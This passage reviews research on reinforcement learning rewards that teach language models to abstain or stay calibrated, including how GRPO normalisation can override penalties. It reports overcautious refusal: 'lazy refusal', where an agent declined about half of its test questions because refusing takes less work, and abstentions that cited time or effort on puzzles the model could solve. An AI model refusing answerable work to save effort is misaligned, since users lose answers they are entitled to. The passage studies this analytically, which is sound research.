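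When reinforcement learning started from the original model, a 10% share worked fairly well. The agent declined 6% of the test questions, and accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.3%. At 30%, it declined 52% of the questions and accuracy fell to 30.5%. Zhang and colleagues call this "lazy refusal", because declining takes much less work than a multi-step search.

They also tried reinforcement learning on a model that had first imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model. This model never refused after the imitation stage. After reinforcement learning with 30% unanswerable questions, it still declined only 1.8% of the test questions, probably because it had produced too few refusals for the reward to reinforce. The same mixture and binary reward had made the other starting model refuse too often, so developers cannot assume that a 10% share will work for every model.

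### AbstentionBench

Song's group tested small models they had trained themselves. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same loss in models that other developers had released. Their benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, leave the user's intention unclear, or omit a necessary fact. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question from existing exam problems.

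A language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The broad definition of abstention included caveats, requests for clarification and corrections of a false premise. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. Most models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, with the models they were built from. They also tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an Allen Institute for AI model family with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

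| Starting model | Later model | Added training | Abstention recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Supervised, on reasoning text | 0.66 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | s1.1 32B | Supervised, on reasoning text | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| Tülu 3 8B before RLVR | Tülu 3 8B | RLVR | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| Tülu 3 70B before RLVR | Tülu 3 70B | RLVR | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.79 |

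AbstentionBench's best-known finding is that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average, which is the mean of the first two falls, 20 and 28 percentage points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, though people often cite the figure as evidence against it. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 learned by imitating reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. They may have inherited a reluctance to refuse that reinforcement learning created in R1. They may also have lost the habit of refusing by copying thousands of solutions that end in a definite answer. The benchmark cannot separate these explanations.

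The Tülu comparison does isolate reinforcement learning, and the loss there was only one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a degradation, but it could be noise, since they tested one checkpoint at each size and their judge is wrong 12% of the time. Song's much larger effect does not necessarily conflict with this result. Song's group trained only on mathematics, while Tülu's RLVR stage also included instruction-following tasks. Song's group also counted only an exact "I don't know" as an abstention, while AbstentionBench accepts a caveat.

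Another result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always destroy refusal. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, had a recall of 0.66, the same as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. OpenAI has not published the rewards it used, so the reason is unknown.

Both imitation-trained models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and on UMWP made it worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain accordingly. This would be expected if the models can detect a missing fact but their training gave them no incentive to stop there. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found no steady improvement in abstention among larger models or models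 tuned with reinforcement learning.

### Supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on decision tasks

Unanswerable questions test only one part of calibrated refusal. When a question does have an answer, the model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, published in January 2026 by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, a group based largely at Amazon Web Services, directly compares how supervised fine-tuning and RLVR affect this estimate. The group trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to choose from a fixed list of options.

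They trained each model on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and separately on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation data, which the model had to label safe or unsafe. They then tested the models on the remaining data and on a similar dataset that the models had not trained on. For RLVR, they used GRPO with a binary reward and no KL penalty. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the token that stated its decision. The table averages their results over the three models.

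| Test | Accuracy: start | Supervised | RLVR | ECE: start | Supervised | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0% | 76.3% | 79.8% | 0.226 | 0.074 | 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 86.3% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.113 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 79.8% | 83.0% | 84.6% | 0.189 | 0.090 | 0.153 |

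RLVR produced the most accurate models and supervised fine-tuning the best calibrated ones. RLVR also reduced calibration error in all twelve combinations of model and test, even though a binary reward is thought to harm calibration. The confidence scores hardly changed, and most were close to 1 both before and after RLVR. A model that is always 100% sure has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so its calibration error falls whenever it gets more answers right. On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR models were wrong 20.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.187. Such confidence scores are nearly useless for deciding when to refuse, because almost every answer passes almost any threshold.

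To find out why RLVR did not correct the confidence, Yaldiz and colleagues also sampled 64 responses to each training question from the starting models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. This left almost no lower-confidence responses for the reward to reinforce.

In a second test, Yaldiz and colleagues took cases where the model was nearly certain of its decision and replaced the reasoning before the decision with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option in at least 92% of cases, again with near certainty. The decision token seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

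This result also weakens the comparison between the two training methods. The supervised models learned to state a decision without reasoning, while the RLVR models reasoned first. If a decision token after reasoning always has a probability near 1, some of the difference in calibration comes from the reasoning rather than the reward. A fairer test would have included supervised models that reasoned. The experiment is still relevant to deployed models, most of which now reason before they answer.

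### Binary rewards that did not worsen calibration

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports much the same pattern in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on identical data with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The supervised version had a calibration error of 0.034. The GRPO version had an error of 0.135, slightly below the starting model's, and again the improvement came from higher accuracy. The Qwen team had already used GRPO on the starting model, so most of the damage to calibration may have happened before the experiment began.

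By contrast, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that RLVR made models excessively confident in wrong answers. They argue that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that would reduce calibration error. These findings are compatible if the starting models differed. A binary reward pushes a model to put all its probability on its best answer, but a model that is already 99% sure can hardly become more confident, so any gain in accuracy lowers its calibration error. In a model that starts out less confident, the same push can raise confidence faster than accuracy.

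Li, Du and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for binary rewards in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, and distillation, in which a stronger model guides the student's own responses token by token. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few next tokens, averaged over the whole solution.

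They then sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident 10%. Using only the confident solutions raised the GRPO model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. Most of the GRPO model's gain came from two AIME exams with 30 problems each, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, the binary reward had clearly not destroyed the information in the model's probabilities.

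Li's group probably found a useful signal where Yaldiz's did not because it measured confidence over the whole solution, including any uncertain steps, and not just at the final token. Li's group was also picking the best of several solutions to the same problem, whereas refusal requires comparing different problems to find the ones the model is likely to fail.

Li and colleagues also tested the second ability, using the model's confidence just before it began to reason. They calculated the probability that the model was more confident about a problem it could solve than about one it could not, where 0.5 is chance. The starting model scored 0.594 on average, the distilled model 0.644, the supervised model 0.526 and the GRPO model 0.320. The GRPO model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail, so refusing whenever this early confidence was low would have meant declining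 mostly the wrong problems.

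## Rewards that score "I don't know" separately

Developers can avoid punishing an honest "I don't know" in training by giving it its own score. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. Such a reward usually makes a model abstain more, which reduces errors even if the model chooses at random which questions to skip. A fall in wrong answers therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to recognize what it doesn't know.

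The number of correct answers the model gave up is more informative. Suppose a model that answers everything gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a retrained version abstains on 20 of the 100. If it chose those 20 at random, it would lose about 12 correct answers and its selective accuracy would stay at 60%. If it lost only 3, its selective accuracy would rise to 71%, a loss of 15 correct answers per 100 abstentions instead of 60. This rate only estimates the share of declined questions the model could have answered, because retraining can also change which questions it gets right. But readers can calculate it from the totals that most papers publish.

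### TruthRL

Wei's group, most of whom work at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and on three benchmarks not used in training: NaturalQuestions, which asks for single facts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. They did this with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

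For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Under group normalisation, these values give the same advantages as 1 and 0, so the score for abstaining is the only real difference between the two rewards. The table shows averages across the four benchmarks.

| Model | Correct: binary | Ternary | Wrong: binary | Ternary | Abstained: ternary | Selective accuracy: binary | Ternary |
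|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 36.7% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 37% | 60% |
| Llama, with documents | 52.2% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 52% | 70% |
| Qwen, no documents | 28.6% | 18.6% | 70.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 29% | 59% |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 49% | 72% |

Before training, the models abstained on 8% to 16% of questions. The binary reward reduced this to 2% or less. The ternary reward raised it to between 37% and 69%, and the models lost 12 to 22 correct answers per 100 abstentions. They would have lost 29 to 52 by abstaining at random, so they had learned a good deal about which questions to decline.

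Results on a subset of CRAG support this. On questions that almost none of the tested methods could answer, the ternary Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time, compared with 24% on CRAG as a whole. The binary model gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions in this subset.

GRPO applies the reward's threshold by comparing the numbers of correct and wrong answers in a group of responses. If *c* of the *n* responses are correct and *w* are wrong, the average reward is (*c* − *w*)/*n*. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage before normalisation is (*w* − *c*)/*n*. Training therefore reinforces "I don't know" when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, and discourages it when the reverse is true. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +0.5 before normalisation, so Wei and colleagues aren't quite right that any group with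 a correct answer penalises abstention.

They also varied the score for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with documents. With scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the thresholds for answering are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, and got 57.7%, 56.6% and 50.5% of all questions right. When the score rose from 0 to 0.5, the model lost 63 correct answers per 100 extra abstentions. A model that judges its chances well should lose about that many, because the extra questions it declines should be those it has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. When the score rose from −0.5 to 0, the model lost only 13 per 100, so the model trained with −0.5 was probably answering many questions it had little chance of getting right.

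Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best score for an abstention, but they judged the models mainly by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the reward that gives 0 for abstaining. If the test also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2.

### A separate model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) introduced Reinforced Hesitation, which keeps the score for abstaining at 0 and varies the penalty for a wrong answer. They first tested whether prompts could get models to abstain, by telling 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained. On GPQA's harder science questions, a few models responded to the penalty, and GPT-4o's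 abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at 100 points.

They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the results on 2,538 validation problems. The last column compares each model with the one trained at λ = 0.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost per 100 abstentions |
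|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 93.9% | 93.3% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 14 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 91.8% | 93.4% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 87.0% | 94.0% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 52 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 65.6% | 95.8% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 75 |

Coverage fell and selective accuracy rose with every increase in the penalty, as the threshold formula predicts. Every model also did better than random abstention, which would have lost 89 correct answers per 100. The biggest improvement came at λ = 1, where wrong answers fell by almost half and correct answers by less than one point. About a quarter of the drop in wrong answers came from fewer badly formatted answers, which the researchers counted as wrong.

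The higher penalties helped much less. Between λ = 5 and λ = 10, the model's correct answers fell by another 19 points, while its wrong answers fell by 2.5. It lost 88 correct answers per 100 extra abstentions, compared with 94 if it had declined at random among the questions the λ = 5 model answered. The trade is still worthwhile if an error really deserves a ten-point penalty, but the model could barely distinguish its remaining errors from its correct answers.

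Mohamadi and colleagues also scored every model at every penalty. At penalties of 0, 1 and 10, the model trained with that penalty scored highest. At 2 and 5, the model trained with the next lower penalty scored highest, but only by 0.01 points per question or less. They also used the validation problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should.

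The pattern was sharper in logic puzzles where the solver has to work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. Qwen3-1.7B trained with λ = 1 abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, although the prompts did not label the difficulty. Its selective accuracy was about 95%, compared with 84% for the model trained with λ = 0.

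The λ = 10 model sometimes abstained when it shouldn't have. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved in 86% to 100% of attempts and the λ = 10 model declined in 69% to 100% of attempts. Declining makes sense for the two puzzles with success rates of 86% and 88%, which are below the 91% threshold, but not for the other three, which the λ = 0 model almost always solved.

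In reasoning tasks, a model can abstain on a problem it is able to solve because one attempt failed. When the researchers repeated each puzzle that the λ = 1 model had declined until it answered, up to 64 times, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%. About four in five of the new answers were correct, so the model could solve most of the puzzles it had declined, and abstaining was a reasonable response to a failed attempt. Of 44 abstentions that the researchers read, 59% cited time or effort. The training setup encouraged this, because it cut responses off at 4,096 tokens and the prompt told the model to abstain if it could not finish.

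Models with different penalties can also be combined. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each MATH problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to the next whenever a model abstained. The full chain got 90.0% right using an average of 1.58 queries per problem, while a majority vote over 16 responses from the λ = 0 model got 91.1%. The chain is less useful for controlling errors. Without the λ = 0 model at the end, it got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the λ = 1 model alone.

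### Varying the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) scored correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1, and varied the score for abstaining. They used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

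| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

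The effect of a high abstention score depends heavily on the model. At the lowest score, −0.5, both models stopped abstaining altogether, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average. Abstaining therefore never has a higher expected score than guessing.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate scores for "I don't know", from about −0.25 to 0.3, consistently reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, but their table only partly supports this. At −0.25, Granite's wrong answers barely changed and Qwen's increased. At 0, Granite made few errors because it declined most questions, and at 0.3 it declined all of them. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

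The most convincing result is from Qwen trained with a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know". Its wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, and its selective accuracy rose from 71% to 82%. Compared with the version trained at −0.5, which answered every question, it lost about 31 correct answers per 100 abstentions, half as many as it would have lost by abstaining at random.

### When the model never tries abstaining

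On the open-ended problems in MATH, the same method failed to teach Granite to abstain. Training with a score of −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but its abstention rate was zero. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, meaning that the model sampled too few abstentions to learn from. The same probably happened with some of Song's and Zhang's models.

Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of these problems. At that rate, with eight responses per problem, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. More generally, suppose a model abstains with probability *p*, an abstention earns *r*, and an answer earns *a* on average. The expected reward is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*a*. If training adjusts the log-odds of abstaining, the expected reward changes at the rate

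*p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *a*).

The last factor determines whether abstaining is worthwhile, and the first two determine how strongly training can change how often the model abstains. At *p* = 0.3, the first two multiply to 0.21. At *p* = 0.0003, they multiply to 0.0003, so the push towards abstaining is 700 times weaker even when the benefit is the same. On MedMCQA, "I don't know" was listed as a fifth option, and Granite chose it 6.6% of the time before training, which was often enough for the reward to have an effect.

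A model can also stop abstaining during training and be unable to relearn it. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a binary reward until it stopped abstaining, then switched to a reward that favoured abstaining on questions it could not answer. Its abstention rate stayed at zero because it no longer sampled any abstentions for the new reward to reinforce.

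The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that the model at least produces "I don't know". Jha and colleagues tried two versions. In one, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers in the training data with "I don't know". In the other, they followed the existing R-Tuning method and replaced the answers only on questions the model had got wrong. Both versions solved the exploration problem. After reinforcement learning with a score of −0.5, Granite abstained on 39% of MATH problems with the random labels and 44% with R-Tuning.

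Neither taught the model to abstain on the right problems. With the random labels, Granite got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong. Jha and colleagues point out that this halves the original model's errors while lowering accuracy by about ten points. But the version trained without the supervised stage got 66% right and 34% wrong. Relative to that version, the abstaining model lost 79 correct answers per 100 abstentions, which is worse than declining at random. The supervised stage probably also made the model worse at mathematics.

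The MedMCQA results are an even clearer example of a model merely abstaining more often. With random labels and a score of −0.25, Granite abstained on 21% of questions. That was three times as often as without the supervised stage, but selective accuracy was 49% rather than 50%. This is unsurprising, because random labels teach a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it, which it must then learn through reinforcement learning. R-Tuning's labels do show when to say it, but about 60% of them were "I don't know". Jha and colleagues think the model never recovered from such a high proportion, and suggest 20% to 30% instead.

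### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

A model that has to explain its refusal can't do well by refusing at random. *Abstain-R1* describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to say what information is missing from an unanswerable question. In one example, the question defines a number *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*, but never defines *y*. The model should reply "I don't know" and point out that *y* is undefined.

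The researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples of reasoning, answers and explained refusals. They then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems from Song and colleagues' dataset, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. A small language model judged the explanation against a reference. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. Correct formatting earned a separate point.

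This reward scores a refusal below a wrong answer on any question that has an answer, whereas TruthRL scores the refusal higher. It therefore teaches the model to detect defective questions, but the model still scores best by guessing when a sound question is too hard.

The penalty for refusing answerable questions matters because the model can't reliably distinguish them from unanswerable ones. Suppose it has a 50% chance of solving a problem if the problem is answerable, and can correctly explain what is missing if it isn't. With no penalty, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds one third. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 60%. The researchers tested three penalties on about 2,900 questions from several fields.

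| Score for refusing an answerable question | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

With no penalty, the model refused 36.2% of the questions it should have tried to answer, and failed to refuse 17.6% of those it should have refused. With the full penalty, these rates were 20.4% and 31.9%. Overall, the penalty reduced the first kind of error and increased the second, but the step from −0.5 to −1 slightly reduced both. A stronger penalty shouldn't make a model refuse more of the questions it should refuse, so the slight drop in the second kind of error may be noise.

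Subtracting the refusal rate on sound questions from the rate on unanswerable ones shows whether a model can tell them apart. The difference is zero for a model that refuses at random. Before training, it was −9 points, so the original model refused sound questions more often than unanswerable ones. After training, it was 46, 41 and 48 points for the three penalties. Training taught the model to detect unanswerable questions, while the penalty mainly changed how readily it refused. The improvement was smaller on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark outside the training data, where the difference rose from 15 to 23 points.

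*Abstain-R1* also demonstrates the exploration problem. Without the supervised stage, reinforcement learning still taught the model to refuse 65.1% of unanswerable questions, because the original model already refused some of them. But the model correctly explained what was missing in only 8.5% of cases, compared with 55.1% for the full method. The original model had produced a correct explanation only 0.6% of the time, so the extra 0.7-point reward had almost nothing to reinforce.

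### Estimating what the model knows during training

TruthRL's ternary reward gives an abstention the same score on every question. Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention only where the model lacks the answer. They sampled 256 responses to each training question in advance and marked the question as unknown if none was correct. On unknown questions, they scored "I don't know" as +1 and everything else as −1. This did not improve on the ternary reward. Llama's score of correct minus wrong answers, averaged across the four benchmarks, fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They suspect that the labels went out of date as training changed what the model could answer.

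Gao and colleagues' KARL updates the estimate continually, using the group of responses that GRPO already samples. If at least one response in the group is correct, a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

This rule sets a lower threshold than the plain ternary reward. Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group attempt an answer, each with probability *q* of being right. If the eighth response abstains, it earns +1 with probability (1 − *q*)⁷, so abstaining beats answering when (1 − *q*)⁷ > *q*, which holds when *q* is below about 0.2. The threshold rises if other responses also abstain, because fewer attempts could produce a correct answer.

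KARL applies the rule in two stages. In the first, half of the training questions use a binary reward, so the model improves its answers before it learns to decline. In the second, all questions use the rule. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on NaturalQuestions and compared it with versions trained on other rewards.

| Training on NaturalQuestions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Correct minus wrong |
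|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% | −16.6 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% | 12.6 |
| Ternary reward, as in TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% | 23.4 |
| KARL's rule from the start | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 72% | 22.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% | 26.0 |

Compared with the binary version, the full KARL method lost 33 correct answers per 100 abstentions and the ternary version lost 40. Random abstention would have lost 56, so both models had learned something about which questions to decline.

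The ternary reward trains for the score in the last column, but KARL scored higher on it in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four benchmarks. The ternary reward did better only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions.

The improvement seems to have come from the order of training rather than the estimate of the model's knowledge. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's rule from the start, without the binary reward in the first stage, the score was 22.0, slightly below the plain ternary reward's. Starting with the binary reward kept the model from falling back on abstention before it had learned which questions it could answer.

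## When the training algorithm overrides the reward

The order of KARL's training stages mattered more than its reward rule, and the training algorithm can matter even more. Because of the algorithm, a developer who sets a penalty of 9 for wrong answers can get the same updates as with a penalty of 1, and a developer who sets a reasonable threshold can get a model that refuses everything.

### What group normalisation removes

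Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. He and colleagues work out what this does when the responses in a group earn only two different rewards. Call the higher reward *H* and the lower one *L*, and let *s* be the share of responses that earned *H*. The average reward is *sH* + (1 − *s*)*L*. A response that earned *H* is therefore (1 − *s*)(*H* − *L*) above the average, and one that earned *L* is *s*(*H* − *L*) below it. The standard deviation is (*H* − *L*)√(*s*(1 − *s*)), so after the division the advantages are

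√((1 − *s*)/*s*) for *H* and −√(*s*/(1 − *s*)) for *L*.

The gap *H* − *L* cancels out, so the advantages depend on how many responses earned each reward, not on how large the rewards are.

Suppose six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong. Abstaining earns the higher reward, so *s* is 0.75, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Without the division, the advantage would be −0.75 with a penalty of 1 and −6.75 with a penalty of 9. The table gives normalised advantages for this group and two others.

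| Group of eight responses | Penalty λ | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong, 6 abstentions | 1 | – | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong, 6 abstentions | 9 | – | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 correct, 4 wrong | 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| 4 correct, 4 wrong | 9 | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| 1 correct, 1 wrong, 6 abstentions | 1 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 1 correct, 1 wrong, 6 abstentions | 9 | +0.66 | −2.63 | +0.33 |

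The penalty only matters in groups that contain all three outcomes. When Wei and colleagues raised the score for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, TruthRL's abstention rate rose from 15% to 34%. Under normalisation, that change can only have come from these groups.

Such groups become scarce once a model abstains most of the time. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse groups of *G* responses with one answer and the rest abstentions. By the formula above, the answer's advantage is +√(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong, which is ±2.65 for a group of eight. If the answer is right with probability *q*, its average advantage is (2*q* − 1)√(*G* − 1). This is positive whenever *q* is above 0.5, whatever the penalty, so in these groups every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

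With a penalty of 4.5, for example, the threshold should be 0.82. Answering a question with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average, yet training makes the model answer it more often until several answers start to appear in each group. The size of the penalty then matters again, and training makes answering less likely. Che and colleagues show that the model ends up answering such a question at a rate of roughly 1/*G*, where *G* is the group size, so the penalty hardly affects how often it refuses.

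They tested part of this on questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, training only a four-parameter gate that chose whether to answer or abstain. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same updates. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate below which this happened by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

Normalising may still help training. He and colleagues cite one paper that credits the division with better convergence and stability, and another that found it made training more sample-efficient. The division also does little harm with a binary reward, because the gap between the two rewards is the same for every question, so dividing only changes how much weight each question gets. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two popular variants, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which omits the division,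 and DAPO, which changes which groups contribute to an update. The division becomes a problem when a developer uses the size of the reward to convey information to the model, such as how bad an error is.

### Overconfident forecasts of chance events

The size of the reward also carries information when a model has to forecast something that depends on chance. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of rain at 70% may still see a dry day, so the reward has to compare the stated probability with the outcome. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) set the reward to the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the actual outcome. A model that states 70% earns ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability earns the most on average.

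They compared standard GRPO with a version without normalisation and with two algorithms that use other baselines. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other responses in the group as its baseline, and PPO uses the reward predicted by a second network that it trains.

In a simulation, Bereket and Leskovec divided 10,000 questions among 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". The model was just a table of parameters that picked a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. Standard GRPO pushed that probability to 1% for every category whose true chance was below 50% and to 99% for every category above 50%. The other three algorithms learned the true probabilities almost exactly.

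They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from a laboratory experiment in which biologists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes in human cells. The model had to state the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. It was tested on genes that were not in the training data. In the table, ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case, and accuracy counts a forecast above 50% as a "yes".

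| Algorithm | ECE: simulation | ECE: CRISPR | Ranking: simulation | Ranking: CRISPR | Accuracy: simulation | Accuracy: CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Removing one division reduced the calibration error on the CRISPR data from 0.292 to 0.036. Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The gap in calibration is probably a bit larger than a careful developer would see, because of how Bereket and Leskovec chose checkpoints. For the other algorithms, they chose the one with the best validation reward. For GRPO, they used the same late checkpoint to see where training would end up, although its validation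 reward had started to fall early on.

A group with only two forecasts shows why this happens. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the responses state 70% while the other half state 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts earn 0.25 more than the 70% forecasts. If it doesn't, they earn 1.10 less. On average they earn 0.15 less, so the reward correctly favours the honest forecast. After normalisation, however, the better half of the group gets +1 and the worse half gets −1, whatever the gap between them. The 90% forecasts get +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average of +0.4. Training therefore reinforces the overconfident forecast, because it wins more often and normalisation removes the size of its losses.

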